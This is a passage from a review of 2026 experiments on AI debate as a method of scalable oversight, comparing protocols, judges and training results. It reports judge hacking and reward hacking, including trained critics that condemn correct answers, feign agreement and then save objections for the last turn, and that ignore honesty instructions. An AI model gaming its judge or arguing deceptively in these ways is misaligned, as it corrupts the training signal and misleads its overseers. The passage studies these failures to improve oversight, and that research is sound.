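Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play a prover–estimator game on QuALITY, the set of questions about long texts used in the earlier debate studies. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover split this claim into subclaims, the estimator gave each a probability, and the prover chose where to continue. The estimator could read the text, so the experiment did not test debate with a hidden source. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 took the place of the human judge, with a majority vote over several checks.

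Both players started as copies of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, a very small model. Guan and Hou also tried versions with 3 billion and 8 billion. They updated the estimator at every training step to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the judge model's verdict. They updated the prover every fifth step with reinforcement learning. This follows the advice of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update so that the prover always faces a well-trained opponent.

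Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without lasting improvement. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the model hardly changed from its starting point. The larger models did no better. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

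Guan and Hou planned to compare prover–estimator debate with a single model that answers directly and with an ordinary recursive debate in which a challenger picks the subclaim. They report only a comparison of trained players with untrained ones and give no final accuracy for any of the three methods, so their results cannot show whether prover–estimator debate did worse than the other two.

They attribute the failure to a mismatch between incentives and optimization, since a game may reward honesty at its equilibrium without giving models a learnable path there. They also call the failure structural, not just a matter of scale. That claim is hard to accept because the limitations they list include small models, shallow debates and no direct training in how to split a claim.

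The models and the training are the most likely causes. An estimator that answers "50%" even when it has the text probably cannot understand it well enough. The prover received about 20 updates in 100 training steps, which may be too few to change its behavior. According to the abstract, players learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but a prover that barely changed cannot have learned much.

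The lack of a fixed structure may also have contributed. In the theory, a fixed rule determines how subclaims combine to support the main claim. Guan and Hou's prover wrote subclaims freely, and nothing ensured that they supported the main claim. Guan and Hou propose a more structured format that restricts subclaims to a few types, such as a quotation or a contradiction.

The incentives remain largely untested. Guan and Hou's description of the rewards omits the consistency check between rounds and the requirement that the prover name the direction of the estimator's error, both of which are essential to the proof. An experiment whose players do not respond to their rewards also cannot show whether better rewards would make them honest.

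Still, the broader concern about learning is reasonable. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that very little earlier work analyzes learning in debate. The two closest studies it cites prove that average play approaches an equilibrium, but they give debaters a procedure that searches the enormous space of arguments for them. A small language model has no such procedure. A more informative experiment would train the estimator until its probabilities were reliable, as Guan and Hou suggest, before training the prover against it.

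### Resolving a disagreement step by step

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, published in July 2026, keeps the idea of narrowing a dispute but removes the competition between debaters. Two expert models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning, lists every point of conflict, judges which side has the stronger case on each, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other one. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model gives the final verdict.

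The team used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two experts was initially right. One pair of experts was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges in the main comparison were GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Independent statements from both experts | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
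| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger expert's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by about 13 points overall. But with GPT-4o and Claude, judges did slightly better when they just read independent statements from both experts. Always accepting Claude's first answer would have worked even better.

For this pair, the team also compared judges of different strength. Disagreement resolution was 6.3 points better than debate on average for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the two stronger groups. The team suggests that stronger judges can learn from watching experts attack each other. The pair had only 367 questions, so differences of 3 or 4 points could easily be due to chance.

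The two methods differ in much more than structure:

| Feature | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' goal | Defend an assigned answer | Find the correct answer |
| Changing sides | Not allowed | Allowed at every turn |
| Length | Always five rounds | Ends as soon as the experts agree |
| Form of a turn | Up to 150 words of prose | Numbered reasoning steps, a list of conflicts and a confidence rating |
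| What the judge reads | The complete debate | Both final positions and a note on whether the experts agree |

The experts' freedom to change sides probably matters most. They reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and by the team's count, the judge, GPT-4o mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The accuracy of disagreement resolution therefore mostly measures how often two experts agree on the right answer. The judge had to settle a remaining dispute in only 12 cases, so the study provides little evidence on whether narrowing a dispute helps a judge decide it.

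Debate also did surprisingly badly. One of the two answers was always correct, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%, but debate scored below that in seven of the 12 combinations of judge, experts and question set. The debates may have misled these judges, or the judges may sometimes have chosen an answer that neither expert defended. Debate with stronger judges, or with debaters selected for better arguments, would be harder to beat.

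The team repeated the comparison on questions where each expert was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution averaged about 59% and debate about 42%, so the advantage does not depend on one expert being better than the other. To isolate the effect of structure, the team would need another condition in which experts list their conflicts in the same form but cannot change sides.

The method also assumes, as the team states, that the experts try to be honest. When both experts settle on a wrong answer, the judge almost always accepts it, which the team calls an agreement trap. With GPT-4o and Claude, the judges got roughly 43% of questions wrong, nearly all because of this trap. An opponent who had to keep defending the other answer would at least have shown the judge that the answer was open to dispute.

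## Proposer and critic debates with stronger models, 2026

In a proposer–critic debate, one model answers a question, another criticizes the answer, and a judge decides whether it is correct. The models write ordinary prose, but each has a fixed role. The proposer chooses its own answer, as debaters did in the 2018 game, so researchers do not have to supply a plausible wrong answer for a debater to defend. Several teams tested this format in 2026 on programming, logic and mathematics problems, where the judge can see the whole problem.

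| Version | What the judge reads |
|---|---|
| Answer only | The proposer's answer |
| Two turns | The answer and a critique |
| Three turns | The answer, a critique and the proposer's rebuttal |
| Four turns | The same three turns and a final reply from the critic |

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that Google DeepMind's team keeps only the proposer's first answer at deployment. This makes the format well suited to training. The critic's role is to make the training reward more accurate, so it can argue one-sidedly, and may even lie, as long as the proposer learns to answer correctly.

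Training requires measuring answer accuracy (how often the proposer's answer is right) as well as judge accuracy. In most earlier experiments the researchers supplied both answers, so only judge accuracy could change. In training, the proposer's answers can improve while the judge becomes less accurate.

### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested the format without training any models. Their debates had four steps:

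1. The proposer writes a solution.
2. The critic reads it and decides whether to agree or disagree.
3. Both write two speeches, at the same time in each round, and neither can change sides.
4. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct.

The critic may agree with the proposer, which is unusual. Even in the open debates that Kenton and colleagues studied in 2024, one side always had to oppose the other's answer. The main baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution for two rounds without a critic.

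The proposers were right more often than not, which is why the team scored judges by macro-F1. This is the average of two F1 scores, one for each of the judge's possible verdicts:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

If 60.8% of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 60.8%. Its F1 is about 0.76 for "correct" but zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.38.

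*When does debate help a weak judge?*, which the same team rewrote in June 2026, adds mathematics to the original tests on programming and logic. The task in each logic puzzle is to find the rule that turns one colored grid into another. The scores below are macro-F1.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
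| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
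| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. In four of those five, it also beat showing the judge the answer alone, which is the closest baseline to ordinary training with a model as judge. The gain is less useful in the fifth, gpt-oss on mathematics, because the judge did just as well with the answer alone. Hearing the proposer defend its answer had made the judge worse, and adding the critic only brought the judge back to that level.

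In the three combinations on code and logic where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals 94–99% of the time. So a single critique seems to be enough for labeling answers.

Debate doesn't help when the judge is too weak to use the critique, but the judge's ability to solve the problems alone doesn't determine whether debate helps. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone but gained a lot from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and gained nothing. Elasky and colleagues explain the difference by two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In each of the five combinations they examined on code and logic, either both conditions held or both failed.

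In a sample of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking 67–82% of the time without a critic. With a critic, it did so only 16–31% of the time and otherwise mostly summarized what the debaters had said. The team acknowledges that five combinations are too few to establish a general rule.

A judge can also be too strong to gain much from debate. When the team replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge on code with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The score with debate hardly changed, while the score with consultancy rose to 0.805 from 0.692. Simpler instructions for the original judge had a similar but smaller effect, reducing the advantage to 7.3 points.

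Even the successful judges may not have weighed the arguments very well. On code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is probably because questions that fool the critic are harder. But the team suspects that its judges often simply accepted a stronger model's verdict, despite instructions to verify the solution themselves. A judge could do this even after working through an example.

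A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that a critic who can agree is just part of a more elaborate grader, and that supervision of untrustworthy systems needs an adversarial test. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 favors debate because it rewards judges who give a balanced mix of verdicts, even if they guess. The team responded by reporting accuracy, on which debate beat consultancy by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in the five successful combinations. For the Qwen3.5-122B debaters on code, the gain was 14.0 points in macro-F1 but 7.6 points in accuracy.

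### People and models judging the same debates

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a comparison of human and model judges. It used recent models in the older format, in which two debaters argue assigned sides. Both debaters wrote at the same time, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The team made a second version of each debate with the order of the arguments swapped, giving 200 debates about 100 pairs of statements.

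The debaters also had to keep to a consistent general position. In one debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft, the debater with the false statement had to argue as if such aircraft had never existed. Without this rule, two models trained to be truthful might have ended up making the same claim in different words. The rule serves much the same purpose as the one in the 2018 pixel game that made the liar commit to a digit.

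The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). With consultancy, human accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. These percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people, which are too small to rule out chance as the reason their final accuracies differ.

The human gain is also hard to interpret because the judges started below 50% accuracy. A judge who drops a false belief and then guesses would raise average accuracy without having learned which answer is right. This could account for up to 9 of the 16 points, and 57.6% accuracy among 92 people is not clearly better than guessing. Other participants read the same kind of debate before discussing it in groups, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, though the gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Together, the two results make it likely that people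 learned something.

The model judges began with much more knowledge of the topics. These are their accuracies when the team had not instructed them to hold any particular belief:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
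| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | <0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 was not significant, but that judge's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041). Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, ended up at chance accuracy.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks. A model that already knows the answer has little to gain from a debate and can do worse if a capable debater persuades it to accept a wrong answer. They also suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to the debaters to benefit, and Gemma too far below them. This fits the limits that Elasky and colleagues found, but it does not explain why GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 did not.

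After the debate, GPT-5.2 was still about 33 points more accurate than the human judges, so the results do not show that people are better judges than models. People had more to learn, and the study did not include model judges that knew equally little about the topics.

### Selecting answers by how they fare in debate

Better verdicts are useful for training only if they lead to better answers. In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on the supervision of advanced AI, tested whether they do, without the expense of training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question took about 52,500 calls to the model and cost about $500. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

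The team used best-of-n selection, which draws n answers at random from the pool and keeps the one the judge scores highest. If rank 50 is the best score and rank 1 the worst, the chance of ending up with the answer of rank r is

(r ÷ 50)ⁿ − ((r − 1) ÷ 50)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. The top answer has a 2% chance of selection with one draw and an 18% chance with ten. The same calculation works for critiques, except that they are ranked higher the more they lower the judge's score. The team could therefore vary how many draws each side chose from without generating more text.

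When the judge saw only the answer, stronger selection made the programming solutions more convincing but less accurate. It favored answers that exploited the judge's mistakes, which is called judge hacking. Adding a critique countered judge hacking on programming problems and formal proofs. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming problems and grid puzzles, but lowered it on the proofs.

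On programming problems and puzzles, debate produced better answers than a single proposer given as much extra room to think as the longest debates used, so more text alone does not explain the benefit. On the formal proofs, the extra thinking worked better than debate.

Selecting the strongest critiques had almost no effect on answer accuracy, though this selection should matter most in the game if competition makes debate work. An ordinary prompted critic did about as well. The result is inconclusive because the experiment used only 28 questions and the estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger. A follow-up comment suggests that most of the benefit came from averaging the judge's score over many critiques, which cancels out some of the judge's mistakes.

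One published example shows how a critique can help for a bad reason. A walker starts at the center of a star with N arms, each M points long, and keeps stepping to a random neighboring point. The question is how many steps the walker takes on average to visit every point. The proposer guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1) because it fitted the sample case.

A strong critic tried two arms of one point each. The formula gives 6, and the critic said that the correct answer was 4. The judge's confidence in the proposer fell to zero. The formula is indeed wrong, but the correct answer is 5:

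- The first step reaches one end, and the second returns to the center.
- From there, the walker has an even chance of choosing the other end, and each wrong choice costs two steps, so it needs 3 more steps on average.

A weaker critic had tried the same case, calculated 6 and said that the formula passed. The judge then gave the proposer a 59% chance of being right. In the first debate, the judge reached the correct verdict because the critic confidently stated a wrong number. Such a verdict still gives the proposer the right training signal, but it is little evidence that the judge checked the argument.

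### Better answers from a less accurate judge

Training runs published in July 2026 show how much answer accuracy and judge accuracy can differ. Qwen3-30B-A3B learned to play both proposer and critic on harder questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The team compared training on two-turn and four-turn debates with two kinds of training without a critic, one with rewards from the judge and the other with rewards based on the true answers.

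Answers to unseen questions improved in every run. With the weak judge, both versions of debate did better than training on the judge's view of the answer alone, but worse than training on true answers. When Qwen3-30B-A3B was also the judge, the methods gave similar results, probably because this judge recognized nearly all correct answers from the start.

In the four-turn runs, the judge also rejected more and more correct answers. These rejections rose steeply after the first 50 training steps with the weak judge, and more slowly with the stronger one. The critic had learned to condemn every answer forcefully, whether or not it had found a mistake. It also learned to seem satisfied at first and hold its criticism until the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

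Answers can still improve under such a judge if it approves correct answers at a higher rate than incorrect ones. Suppose that 80 out of 100 answers are correct, and the judge approves 24 of the correct answers and 2 of the incorrect ones. The judge's accuracy is only 42%, worse than a coin toss, but training still favors correct answers because the judge approves 30% of them and only 10% of incorrect ones. High judge accuracy is therefore not strictly necessary, although with a judge this harsh, a small change in approval rates could erase the advantage of correct answers.

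The team presented these results as an illustration. They come from a single random seed, and the team had put more effort into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts. The model also started out good at these questions. The team limited each turn to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words, and allowed another 768 for private reasoning.

### A critic with a word limit

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reported the largest of these training experiments. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model rather than a person rates the outputs. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the task well. It is called judge hacking when a judge sets the reward.

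The Google DeepMind team trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not change during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems alone, slightly more than the trained model could at the start of training, but the trained model soon overtook it.

In the two-turn version, the proposer and critic were the same model with different instructions. Both could reason privately at any length. The judge read the problem, the answer and the critique, and voted eight times. Each side's reward was its share of the votes, so if the proposer won six, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The team used the true answers only to measure the results, except in one run that trained on them to show how well that would work.

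| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the answer | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the answer and a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate raised the score by only 2.1 points, from 72.6 to 74.7, which is about 45% of the gap between the first row (72.6) and the last (77.3). The team estimates a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but says this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

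The results after the peak matter more, because developers who do not know the true answers cannot tell when to stop training and need a method that stays accurate if they go on too long. Without a critic, the proposer's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, whereas training with a critic kept its accuracy near the peak.

The team tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely verdicts match the truth:

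MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers that the judge approves, and TN and FN are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The harsh judge from the earlier example, which was 42% accurate, scores about 0.18, so its verdicts still contain some information. In the DeepMind runs, this score fell steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one.

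These results depended on limiting the critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won almost every debate, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that answer accuracy collapsed. The judge favored length over substance. All three limits gave similar results, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

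The limit applied only to what the judge could read, so the critic could still search for mistakes at length but had little room to explain a subtle one. Kenton and colleagues consider this a serious drawback, and they expect debate training to normally lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrain the players.

Instructions to be honest did not stop critics from arguing against correct answers. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct answers, and early in training it often did. By the end of training, it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic told to find the strongest evidence against the answer, because the reward for rejection influenced it more than the prompt did.

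The team also tested a rebuttal from the proposer, which gave no advantage with the normal judge. With a weakened judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words, three turns worked better than two, and two better than one. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge led to almost the same answer accuracy as the normal judge without one. The test-time results of Elasky and colleagues, where rebuttals changed almost no verdicts, therefore do not settle what rebuttals contribute to training.

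DeepMind's result also seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary critic is enough. In preliminary DeepMind runs, using a critic that did not learn alongside the proposer worked no better than using none. The results may differ because best-of-n selection works on one question at a time, while training can teach a model a trick that works on every question. When the DeepMind team trained on a fifth of the problems, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical ability did. A critic that never changes may be vulnerable to the same kind of trick.

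The judge's task in these runs was also harder than necessary. The judge ruled only on the final answer, so a critic could expose a faulty step and still not win, because the answer might be right by luck. The judge might then have to solve the problem itself. In the recursive debates of 2018 and 2019, a debater could win by refuting a single step, which is much easier to check.

### Rules about the last word

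In both training experiments, the critic had a double advantage because it wrote its attack after reading the answer and also spoke last. OpenAI's team had already worried in 2019 about the advantage of speaking first or last. To address the problem, researchers have mostly proposed rules about who may say what and when, which is the kind of structure that free-text formats had dropped.

The team behind the July runs suggested that both sides write their closing statements at the same time, or that the critic receive a large penalty if the proposer shows that an objection is baseless. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) draws on American high-school policy debate, where speakers cannot introduce new arguments in the closing speeches and the side defending the proposition speaks first and last.

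In a comment on that proposal, Elasky adapted the rule to prose. Each side would have to present its full case at the start, and any later argument would have to respond to something new. Developers could train the judge to enforce this. Simultaneous closing statements would not be enough without such a rule, because both sides could save their best points for the end. For debates that explore a tree of claims, Elasky preferred Barnes and Christiano's 2020 solution, which lets a debater give up some reward for another round.

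Presenting a full case at the start gives up the ability to handle the very long arguments that recursion was meant for. Another commenter warned that extra roles and rules make it harder to predict what self-play will lead to, and that adding them would need a strong justification.

Most of these rules have not been tested in training. Length limits have the best support, but the evidence is only a set of preliminary runs that failed without one. Evidence for giving the proposer the last word is mixed. A rebuttal helped DeepMind's weakened judge but made no difference to the normal one, and Arcadia Alignment found that it hurt on formal proofs.

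More structure can also lower accuracy. Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind had a proposer without a critic write its solution in numbered, length-limited steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary prose and then fell faster. They suspect that keeping to the format diverted some of the model's effort from the mathematics.

Rules about the order and content of arguments also leave debaters free to choose their style. In the debates that Liu and colleagues showed to people, the rules already banned new evidence in the rebuttals, but rewriting one side's speeches still moved verdicts towards that side. The rewrites used early framing, faulty reasoning, jargon or greater length. Each technique moved verdicts by an estimated 7 to 11 points, although none of the four effects was significant on its own. A ban on late evidence would have stopped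 the critic in the July runs from saving a new objection for the end, but the critic could still have overstated an earlier one.
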